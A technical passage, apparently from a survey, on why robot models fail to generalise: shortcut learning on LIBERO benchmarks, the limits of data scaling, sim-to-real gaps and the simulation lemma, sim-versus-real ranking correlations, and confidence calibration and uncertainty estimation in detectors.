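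Models that predict people's movements can also fail in unfamiliar places. In one city, pedestrians at the curb may wait for a gap in traffic, while in another they may step out and expect cars to stop. A model trained in the first city can recognise every pedestrian in the second and still predict their paths wrongly, and more data from the first city would not correct those errors.

### Shortcuts

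A network can lower its training loss by using any cue that predicts the right answer. If every cyclist in the training images rides in a painted lane, the network may learn to detect bicycles, painted lanes, or some mixture of the two. Researchers call it a shortcut when a network relies on a cue, such as the lane, that merely accompanied the right answer in training. Test images from the same streets contain the same coincidence, so a network that uses the shortcut still scores well. The shortcut fails when a cyclist rides on an unmarked road, and it may cause the network to detect a cyclist in an empty painted lane.

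In LIBERO, a given object starts in almost the same place in every run of a task, so a model can reach a bottle by moving to its usual place without locating it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relied on this shortcut. They instructed it to put salad dressing in a basket but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

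The researchers also moved the target object by measured amounts. For OpenVLA and π0, success dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. The collapse to 0.0 per cent described in the paper's abstract applies to moved objects and changed tasks. The models did much better when the researchers changed an object's colour or size.

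A model that uses such a shortcut can almost ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual soup, success fell nearly to zero, and in the runs they examined, the robot tended to fetch the original object. The models' apparent tolerance for reworded instructions therefore came partly from ignoring the instructions.

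Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to rote memorisation, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that such examples do not establish memorisation as the cause. A model might locate a moved bottle correctly and still fail because it never learned the motion needed to reach it. That explanation doesn't fit an arm that grasps at empty air, although Zhou and colleagues present this as an example and do not say how often it happened.

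A further experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* supports the idea that some models make little use of camera images. The researchers moved the target object while the arm was working. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 5.4 per cent of these runs with live images, and in none when the researchers gave it a frozen image from just before the move.

### Results on real robots

Simulated tests are easy to run and repeat, but the simulator differs from the real world. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calls tests on hardware the gold standard but notes that they tend to be narrow in scope, usually with fewer than 15 trials each.

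*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports one of the clearer hardware results. A robot arm had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with familiar arrangements but only 8 of 25 with unfamiliar ones, such as a carrot near the limit of the arm's reach. Further training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts go, raised the unfamiliar result to 17 of 25. In a second task, the arm improved from 0 to 7 successes in 10 trials with the object in a new position.

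In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested their model NEO-VLA on three tasks, including placing a tennis ball on a can, with ten familiar and ten unfamiliar trials per task. NEO-VLA succeeded in 12, 17 and 13 of the 20 trials, π0.5 in 10, 14 and 13, and StarVLA in 1, 2 and 0. Fan and colleagues conclude that their model copes well with new arrangements. The combined totals support this only for the second task, where at least seven of the ten unfamiliar trials must have succeeded. In the first task, anywhere from two to ten could have succeeded.

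### Whether more data removes the problem

Training on more varied data can reduce these failures, because the robot then meets fewer things that are truly new to it. In terms of the bound, a broader P overlaps more with Q, so TV(P, Q) shrinks. There is good evidence that this works to a considerable degree.

Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions to a model's training data. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9 to 79.5. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports a rise from 73.1 to 82.7 when training included altered scenes. Newer models have also improved without training on altered conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for a model trained only on standard LIBERO tasks.

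Training on data from outside robotics can also help a model handle unfamiliar scenes. Fan and colleagues continued training one version of NEO-VLA on robot actions alone and another on robot actions mixed with general image and language examples. In randomly altered simulated scenes, the version trained on mixed data succeeded in 69.4 per cent of runs, compared with 10.7 per cent for the version trained on actions alone.

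But progress has been uneven. Fan and colleagues compiled scores for several models on LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-PRO's harder changes. Test conditions varied between studies, so small differences in score mean little.

| Test (success, %) | π0 | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 53.6 | 84.4 | 89.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus, moved camera | 13.8 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, new starting pose | 6.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
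| LIBERO-PRO, moved objects | 0.0 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed task | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.3 |

NEO-VLA's first stages of training used about 2.2 million recorded robot runs, lasting nearly 10,000 hours. It now tolerates a moved camera very well, but it almost always fails when objects change places or the instruction names a different target. According to *APT*, tolerance of a moved camera is little guide to how a model handles those other changes because none of the changes in LIBERO-Plus alters what the robot is supposed to do. Larger models alone don't explain the improvement, since NEO-VLA has about 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and π0 has about 3 billion.

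Other recent tests show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve models that control humanoid robots. The model that did best on unfamiliar tasks completed 25.2 per cent of them, compared with 80.2 per cent of the tasks it was trained on, and no model averaged more than 15.5 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot models in simulation. All four did worse under unfamiliar conditions, and one fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent.

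Training a model on one set of changes may not help it handle others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without additional training on LIBERO-Plus data. When changes were made before a run began, the model succeeded in 59.2 per cent of cases with the extra training and 59.3 per cent without it. The researchers also gave π0.5 a small number of new demonstrations and tested it on tasks other than those demonstrated. Its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent with a changed camera. They had far fewer demonstrations than Fei and colleagues, which may partly explain the smaller improvement with a changed camera.

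Very broad models also have this problem. *OmniAct* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on controlling simulated robots with unfamiliar bodies. Astra succeeded in 41.1 per cent of runs, compared with 64.7 per cent for a model the researchers built for the task. Astra kept trying new solutions after a failure, but even with twice as many steps it remained 9.9 percentage points behind. A 41.1 per cent success rate is impressive for a general model controlling unfamiliar robots, but it is too low to rely on safely near people.

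Scale may give such mixed results because more data of the same kind quickly covers moderately rare situations but does little for very rare ones. In the earlier example, doubling the training data to 200,000 encounters would cut the number of missing situations from about 370 to 135. For situations that occur once in 10 million encounters, the same doubling would only reduce the missing share from 99 to 98 per cent.

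Sinha and colleagues therefore consider the variety of situations in a dataset more important than its size. They want datasets to include failures and dangerous events, whereas most current ones record experts succeeding. Such examples are hard to collect because recording a dangerous situation faithfully may require putting people and robots in danger. Simulation and internet video avoid that risk, but they differ from a robot's real conditions in other ways.

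Internet-scale training also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to be out of distribution for the internet. Robot developers often start from a vision-language model that another organisation trained, and they can seldom inspect its training data. Without that access, they cannot describe the training distribution P, let alone calculate its distance from the deployment distribution Q.

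Even with full access to the training data, it would be hard to tell whether an input is unfamiliar to a vision-language-action model. These models usually learn from both internet images and robot demonstrations, which differ greatly. The images may show bottles of salad dressing in many positions, while the demonstrations show one bottle in one place. The model may then recognise a bottle 30 centimetres to the left of that place but fail to grasp it. A developer who checked only whether the training data included such bottles would find many, but would have no evidence that the arm could pick this one up.

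## What simulation leaves out

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's sensors would register. If the simulated robot drives into a simulated child, nobody gets hurt.

Simulation is also cheap and fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), notes that graphics processors can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time. Developers can also repeat a simulated test exactly, which they can't do with a physical robot. Drones that learned to fly in simulation have beaten human champions in races.

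Let J be the average score of a policy, meaning the rule by which a robot chooses actions from what it observes. The sim-to-real gap is then a simple difference:

gap = |J_sim − J_real|

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this loss from the differences between simulation and reality that cause it. A simulator can get the colour of the sky wrong without affecting the robot's performance if the robot's camera points at the ground.

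### Where simulators and the real world differ

Some differences between simulated and real sensors corrupt perception. Many fast simulators use an idealised pinhole camera, without lens flare, colour fringes or the skewed images that some real cameras produce when they move. Simulated depth sensors often return the exact distance to every surface, but real ones leave gaps at the edges of objects. Real lidar pulses spread as they travel, and some materials reflect them weakly.

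Developers often simulate sensor errors by adding random noise of a fixed size to each reading. Real noise depends on the surface, the light and the robot's motion, and it can persist from one reading to the next. Averaging ten readings with independent errors cuts the typical error to about a third, but if all ten share the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. A tracker tuned on simulated noise can therefore underestimate the uncertainty in a pedestrian's position.

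Other differences between simulation and reality can make a robot's control less reliable. A real fingertip flattens against a cup, and its friction changes once it starts to slide. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce the contact to a few points and approximate the friction, which can produce unrealistic forces or grasps that wouldn't hold in reality. They also treat most objects and robot parts as perfectly rigid, and developers often have to guess masses and friction. A robot that learned under these conditions may locate a cup correctly but still drop it.

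Simulated motors typically deliver the commanded force at once, while real motors lag, have some play in their gears, and weaken as the battery voltage drops. The manufacturer's software may also filter or limit commands in ways that robot developers can't inspect.

Delays affect both perception and control. If an image reaches the planner a tenth of a second late, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second is half a metre from where the image shows her. The perception network may have located her correctly in the image, but the robot still acts on the wrong position.

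Simulated places also tend to be tidier than real ones, with fewer kinds of object and less detail. A network can't learn to recognise an object that isn't in the simulator, and a robot may hit a protruding handle that the simulated cupboard lacked. Simulated people are even more simplified. Most move in set patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot, so they provide poor training data for a model that predicts where people will walk.

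When a safety operator takes over from one of Waymo's self-driving cars, the company simulates what the car would have done without the operator (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). The simulation has to account for how other people would have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator saw that she wasn't going to cross and didn't slow down. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so a replay of the recording would run that car into the slower simulated one. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded driver with a model of how drivers avoid collisions. For the published results, the model gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how fast they react. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that these differences can decide whether a simulated collision happens.

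Which of these differences matters most depends on the task. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an experiment that combined real physics with simulated camera images, and concludes that visual mismatch was the main source of error. The tests involved moving rigid objects, but contact probably matters more for tasks such as inserting a tube into a rack.

### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a simulated score can be from the real one. Suppose a robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and its return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less, and the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that, in every situation, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most δ in total variation.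 If the rewards themselves are correct, then for any fixed policy

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

where V is the expected return. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single wrong step can cost the robot all its later reward. The other appears because the simulator can be wrong again at every step.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is

0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99

The highest possible return is 100, so a simulator that is 99 per cent right at each step gives almost no guarantee about the real return.

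Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual bound is too pessimistic. Its proof lets the simulator misplace a further 1 per cent of the probability at each step without end, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They corrected for this and obtained

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the example, the corrected bound is 49.7, about half the old one. The old bound is even looser for longer tasks. With γ = 0.999, the old bound on the error is 9,990, though the highest possible return is 1,000. The corrected bound is about 909.

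Lobel and Parr also proved that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing a case that reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its return is 100. On a real sidewalk it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling over and staying down, so an error of 1 per cent per step halves its expected return to about 50.

Most simulators will do better than this, because a typical error doesn't end the task. The lemma also uses the largest error in any situation, including those the robot never meets. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator, but its constant is twice as large. With that version, unrealistic ice doesn't add to the error if the robot never drives on ice in the simulator. Developers still need real measurements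 to find the average error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will have to come from how developers train simulators, because the mathematics can't be tightened much further.

### How training exploits a simulator's mistakes

The lemma applies to a policy that has already been chosen, but training searches for the policy with the highest simulated return. Lobel and Parr show that a robot trained this way can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, which is 99.5 out of 100 in the example.

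Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a high reward more likely, even when they worked only because of a fault in the simulator. If a simulated gripper can lift a block by pressing one finger slightly into its surface, a robot may well learn to lift blocks that way, and it will then fail to lift a real one. Similarly, if simulated drivers always give way, a car can learn to push into traffic.

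A policy can score higher in simulation than on the real robot even if the simulator is too harsh as often as it is too generous. Suppose training compares 1,000 policies that would each succeed in 60 per cent of real runs, and the simulator's mistakes raise or lower each score at random by up to 20 points. The mistakes roughly cancel out across all 1,000 policies, but training keeps the policy with the highest score, which will be close to 80 per cent. On the real robot, that policy will still succeed in only 60 per cent of runs. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby.

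### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers can start by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. They record the commands sent to the robot and the movements that followed, run the same commands in the simulator, and compute the average squared difference between the two sets of positions:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Engineers adjust the simulated friction, masses and delays until the simulated movement closely matches a recording of the real robot. *X2Real* tuned its simulated arms until their positions agreed with those of the real arms to within millimetres. A close match is good evidence only for the kinds of movement in the recording. A simulated arm that matches the real one well while moving through empty air may still behave differently from it when gripping something.

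If the simulator uses the wrong equations, such as treating a flexible part as rigid, no choice of settings will make it match reality. Developers can then train a network to predict the remaining error and add its output as a correction. Some replace the physics calculation with a network altogether. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, found that such networks fail without warning at sudden events such as collisions. They had a network predict a future state in one jump and again in two half-length jumps, and treated a large disagreement as a sign of error. Handing the quarter of cases with the largest disagreements to a conventional solver roughly halved the remaining error. The check was less reliable for a bouncing ball. When gravity and bounciness were far from their training values, it ranked the errors slightly worse than chance at one of the six prediction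 lengths.

Developers can scan a particular place to make a simulation match it. Jain and colleagues turn a two- to five-minute video into a simulated scene in less than an hour. The scene closely copies the room's look and shape, but its contact physics uses the software's default values, and users estimate the objects' masses. Scanning therefore improves the accuracy of perception more than that of control.

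In domain randomisation, developers choose a range for each uncertain setting, such as friction, lighting, camera position or delay, and the simulator draws new values for every run. The policy can't rely on any single value, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. If the real values lie within that range, the policy should also work in the real world.

A robot trained with randomised friction has to drive slowly on every floor if it can't tell which ones are slippery. Randomising friction also does nothing about effects missing from the simulator, such as a floor that bends. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) adds that randomising too much can destabilise training. One solution is to start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

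Developers can also mix real and simulated examples in training, with a share λ of each batch coming from simulation and the rest from real recordings. The simulated examples add variety, and the real ones keep the model close to actual conditions. Jain and colleagues used mixing to make tests in the simulator more meaningful. Their models had learned from real robots and coped badly with simulated images, so the researchers added about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes and tasks that were not in the test. A few hundred training steps greatly improved the agreement between simulated and real scores, but too many made it worse again.

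Some robots adapt after they leave the simulator. Rapid motor adaptation uses the true settings of each simulated run, such as the friction, to train a network that summarises how the surroundings are behaving. The policy then adjusts its actions to that summary. Other developers continue training on the real robot, or run it slowly at first so that errors in the simulated motors and sensors matter less. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing every policy on the real robot, using the results to correct the simulator, and training again.

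### Whether simulated rankings hold on real robots

Developers often use simulators to choose between models, which works only if the best model in simulation is also the best on the robot. They usually check this with a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. Pearson correlation compares the scores and Spearman correlation compares the rankings.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on RoboDojo, a set of robot tests with simulated and real versions, and found that simulated results predicted real ones poorly. Spearman correlations between the two ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of success, and all nine models did worse on the real robot. The losses were large on hanging mugs and inserting tubes, and smaller on tasks with simple contact and room for error.

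*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports a successful repair of faults in how the RoboTwin simulator handled contact. It compares five models' simulated results, before and after the repair, with results from a real two-armed robot.

| Model | Original simulator (of 100) | Repaired simulator (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
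| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The original simulator ranked HyVLA first, but the model came fourth on the robot. Repairing the simulator raised the Spearman correlation from 0.40 to 0.97, a striking improvement that rests on small differences. The top four models are only four successes in 100 apart in the repaired simulator and four in 30 apart on the robot, which could easily be chance. The results firmly support only the conclusion that StarVLA is the weakest, which the original simulator had already shown.

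The repair also made most of the models look better than they were. LingBot-VA failed in 2 per cent of simulated runs and 20 per cent of real ones. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the researchers trained the models separately on real demonstrations before the robot tests. Still, a developer who used the simulated rate to predict real failures would have expected only a tenth as many as occurred.

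Several other recent simulators rank models well. Jain and colleagues tested general-purpose models in six scanned scenes and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.9, with 0.81 in the worst scene. *X2Real* reports 0.84. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 on picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because fewer real trials were available.

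Simulators that generate video with a neural network have more mixed results. Jain and colleagues found that one called Ctrl-World often showed false outcomes when the robot touched an object, and that it ranked models incorrectly. *RoboWorld* (2026), on a newer simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight models. The tests were different, which may explain part of the apparent improvement.

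Scores on a well-known test can also be misleading. Nearly all the models that Jain and colleagues tested succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of runs on LIBERO's simulated tasks, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

A high correlation does not show that the simulated scores are accurate. If a simulator added exactly 30 points to every model's real score, the correlation would be 1. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated scores from reconstructed scenes put three models in the correct order on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but mostly understated their success by 7 to 14 points. A random ordering of three models would also be correct one time in six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when models have similar real scores, and advises developers to test a simulator against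 real trials instead of trusting it because it looks realistic. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses paired simulated and real trials to correct simulated results statistically.

A correct ranking is enough to choose which model to develop further. But to decide whether a robot is safe near people, a developer needs to know how often it fails, and even the top-ranked model may fail too often.

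### Generalisation failure without a simulator

In robotics, generalisation failure is often a sim-to-real gap, in which a model trained on simulated images performs worse on real ones. But models also fail to generalise when no simulator is involved. WalkOCC, which learned from real streets, lost more than half its score at night, and the arm that picked carrots off a conveyor failed most of its real trials with unfamiliar arrangements. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* notes that general-purpose models still struggle in ordinary real surroundings.

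The failure can also occur entirely inside a simulator, as in *X2Real*, where the benchmark's training runs and tests were both simulated. The models that Jain and colleagues tested had the reverse problem. They had learned from real images, and small faults in the simulated ones, such as missing shadows, disrupted them.

A robot can perform worse in the real world than in simulation even when its perception generalises well. It may recognise everything in front of it and still overshoot because its real motors lag, and more varied training images would not help. Developers who train only on real data avoid a simulator's particular errors, but they still have to test the model in conditions its training data did not cover.

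### The claim about fatal crashes

Da and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the harm from the sim-to-real problem, writing that in self-driving cars "fatal crashes happened in real-world executions". They cite the Waymo paper by Schwall and colleagues, which does not support the claim. It covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix and lists 47 contacts between a Waymo car and something else. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues would not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. The paper's figures on fatal collisions describe crashes among human drivers, for comparison.

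The Tempe crash killed someone, but the NTSB's probable cause and contributing factors do not include training or testing in simulation. One investigation can't show that the sim-to-real gap has never contributed to an injury. Such a link would also be hard to establish, because investigators would have to trace a particular error to simulated training data or to a fault that simulated tests had missed. The danger Aljalbout and colleagues describe is plausible, since a robot that has learned from wrong physics or unrealistic people can act on those errors at full speed. But the evidence Da and colleagues cite does not show that such errors have killed anyone.

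## Why a model's confidence is a poor warning

More varied training data and better simulators reduce prediction errors but don't eliminate them, so a robot needs some way to tell which predictions to doubt. Most object detectors attach a confidence, such as 95 per cent, to each object they report, but it often stays high when the prediction is wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A robot therefore can't rely on a drop in confidence as a signal to slow down.

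### Where the number comes from

The last layer of a classifying network gives each label a score z, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a detector with three labels gives part of an image a score of 5 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for post. Softmax turns these into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded), so the detector reports a pedestrian with 94 per cent confidence.

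Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −5, −8 and −9 also give 94 per cent for pedestrian, although the evidence for every label is weak. A baby goat might produce such scores, and softmax would still divide all the probability among the three labels. Some detectors avoid this by converting each score separately with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns −5 into less than 1 per cent.

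Neither function helps if an unfamiliar input produces large scores. Each score is roughly a weighted sum of the features the network extracts from the image, so features twice as strong roughly double the scores. Scores of 10, 4 and 2 give a softmax confidence of 99.7 per cent. Training also tends to push confidence up. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. Even after the network labels every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further by raising its confidence. Ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence on kinds of input missing from the training data.

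Sünderhauf and colleagues warned in 2018 that softmax scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a robot can't combine them with other sensor measurements as if they were.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A predictor is calibrated if, at every confidence level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Detections made with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. To check this, developers sort many labelled predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If a detector makes 1,000 detections at 95 per cent confidence and 800 are right, its accuracy on them is 80 per cent, which is 15 percentage points below its confidence.

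Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If the same detector also reports 1,000 objects at 60 per cent confidence and 580 are right, the second gap is 2 points and the ECE is 8.5 points.

A low average calibration error can hide a large error in the detections that a planner is most likely to act on. Suppose a detector proposes 900 objects at 1 per cent confidence, of which 9 are real, and 100 at 90 per cent, of which 60 are real. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is only 3 percentage points, but the detector is overconfident by 30 points on the 100 high-confidence detections.

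A well-calibrated model's confidence also may not help a robot pick out errors. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives 70 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and wrong predictions. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that gives 95 per cent confidence to every correct prediction and 5 per cent to every wrong one scores 0.0025, even though its ECE is worse, at 5 points.

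For detectors, both measures usually leave out missed detections. A pedestrian whom the detector doesn't report has no confidence number to check.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. At dusk, a distant object may cover so few pixels that a person and a post look the same. More training images wouldn't show which it is, but a better camera or a closer view might.

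Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A goat two metres away in bright sunlight is clear in the image, but a detector trained without any images of goats has little basis for labelling it. Adding such images to the training data would help, whereas driving closer may not. A softmax confidence of 50 per cent does not show which kind of uncertainty the robot faces.

A network that estimates distance can learn to output a variance σ² along with its estimate μ. If x is the true distance, a common loss is

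L = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the first term but increases the second, and the loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for driving with a loss of this form, so that each reported object came with variances for its position and size. Such a network can learn that its errors are larger for distant or blurred objects. But the variance is also a learned prediction, so on an unfamiliar object it can be as wrong as the predicted distance.

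### Random dropout

Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but to estimate epistemic uncertainty, they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times. Each pass uses a slightly different part of the network, and wide disagreement between the passes suggests that training did not determine the answer.

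Sharma used this method on simulated aerial images to plan routes for ground vehicles. The network processed each image 20 times, and each pixel received the label that came up most often. Its uncertainty was

u = (1/C) Σ_c Var(p_c)

where C is the number of labels and Var(p_c) is the variance of label c's probability across the 20 passes. Sharma trained the network on city scenes with little grass and tested it on a suburb, where the passes disagreed strongly about patches of grass. This is some evidence that dropout can reveal unfamiliar inputs. However, the simulator's reference labels did not distinguish grass from road, so they could not show whether the amount of disagreement matched the error rate on grass.

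Twenty passes need 20 times the computation of one. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds, 20 in succession take 0.6 seconds, and a car at 43 mph covers about 11.5 metres in that time. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more processing power and memory. Sharma warns that the delay could be disastrous when a robot has to decide quickly.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, because training pushed them all towards the same answers, and may disagree elsewhere. If each network outputs a distance μ and a variance σ², then

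total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks all predict that a blurred pedestrian is 10 metres away, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The total standard deviation is also 1 metre, all of it from the first term. For an unfamiliar object, they might instead predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The total is then about 2.8 metres, almost all of it from the second term, because the networks disagree. A robot with only one of these networks would have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which is misleadingly small.

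The five networks can agree and still be wrong. If they all learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the painted bike lane to detect cyclists, they will make the same error with the same confidence.

Five networks also need about five times the training, memory and computation of one. That may be acceptable for a small detector, but robot models can be much larger. π0, for example, has 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Five copies would need 30 gigabytes, plus working memory. Sinha and colleagues note that many robot models are already too large to run entirely on the robot and depend on remote computers. Developers would also have to repeat training that can involve thousands of hours of recorded robot movement. They could avoid most of the repeated training by starting every copy from the same partly trained model, but the copies would then share many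 of its gaps.

Repeated predictions can also be hard to combine. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested six dropout passes and a six-network ensemble on ordinary street scenes. The camera detector's calibration error was 8.6 points without either method, 9.5 with dropout and 9.1 with the ensemble, and both methods also made the detector less accurate. Each pass or network produced its own set of boxes around objects, and the software that matched boxes showing the same object often merged neighbouring traffic cones or barriers. The result is therefore evidence of a problem with crowded scenes more than with ensembles in general.

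### Single-pass methods

A single-pass method runs the network once and checks whether its internal features resemble those from training. Beemelmanns and colleagues used detectors that represent each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. They collected these lists for correct detections in the training data and fitted a density model to them. The model gives a high value to a list similar to many of the collected ones and a low value to an unusual one.

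They then used the density to adjust confidence. In one version, the software divides an object's score by a number T, which depends on the density, and applies the sigmoid function to the result. A score of 3 gives 95 per cent confidence when T = 1 and 82 per cent when T = 2. The researchers tuned this adjustment on labelled data and capped how far the density could change T.

The extra computation takes little time. On a data-centre graphics processor, the simpler of two density models took 0.58 milliseconds for a batch of 300. The more elaborate one took 8.99 milliseconds and was slightly better at correcting confidence. A robot's own computer would probably be slower, but it would still need to run the detector only once.

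The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar object nearly the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) treats it as a separate problem to check for at run time. If a network has learned to tell pedestrians from cars mainly by the pedestrians' upright shape, it may represent a mannequin almost exactly as it represents a person. The density will be high, so the software will not lower its confidence.

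### Calibration in bad weather and new cities

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. They compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled data and fit a curve that converts confidence into accuracy. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a stepped curve that never falls as confidence rises. If detections at 95 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time, the curve converts 95 per cent to 80 per cent.

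Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such curves on ordinary street data, then tested them on more ordinary data and on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One curve for all objects | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
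| One curve per type of object | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One curve per type, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Separate curves for cars, pedestrians and other types still helped on corrupted data, but the lidar detector's error was nearly four times as high as on ordinary data. A developer who measured the error only in ordinary conditions would have greatly underestimated it. Adding density to the separate curves made little difference. It helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 10.1 points without correction, 5.1 with separate curves and 3.6 with both.

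Real bad weather affected the calibration of some detectors more than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR's ECE rose from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 20 to 28 in rain. Three versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, stayed below 3 points in all conditions. The researchers trained each detector only once, and DETR was already inaccurate in clear weather, so its poor calibration may be partly due to that training run.

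A detector's confidence can remain accurate while it misses many more pedestrians. One version of YOLO, YOLO11m, detected 55 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 36 per cent at night, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly, from 2.1 to 1.4 points. ECE covers only the pedestrians the detector reports, and about three-quarters of those were real in both conditions. The night images came from a different dataset, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection.

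### Confidence in vision-language-action models

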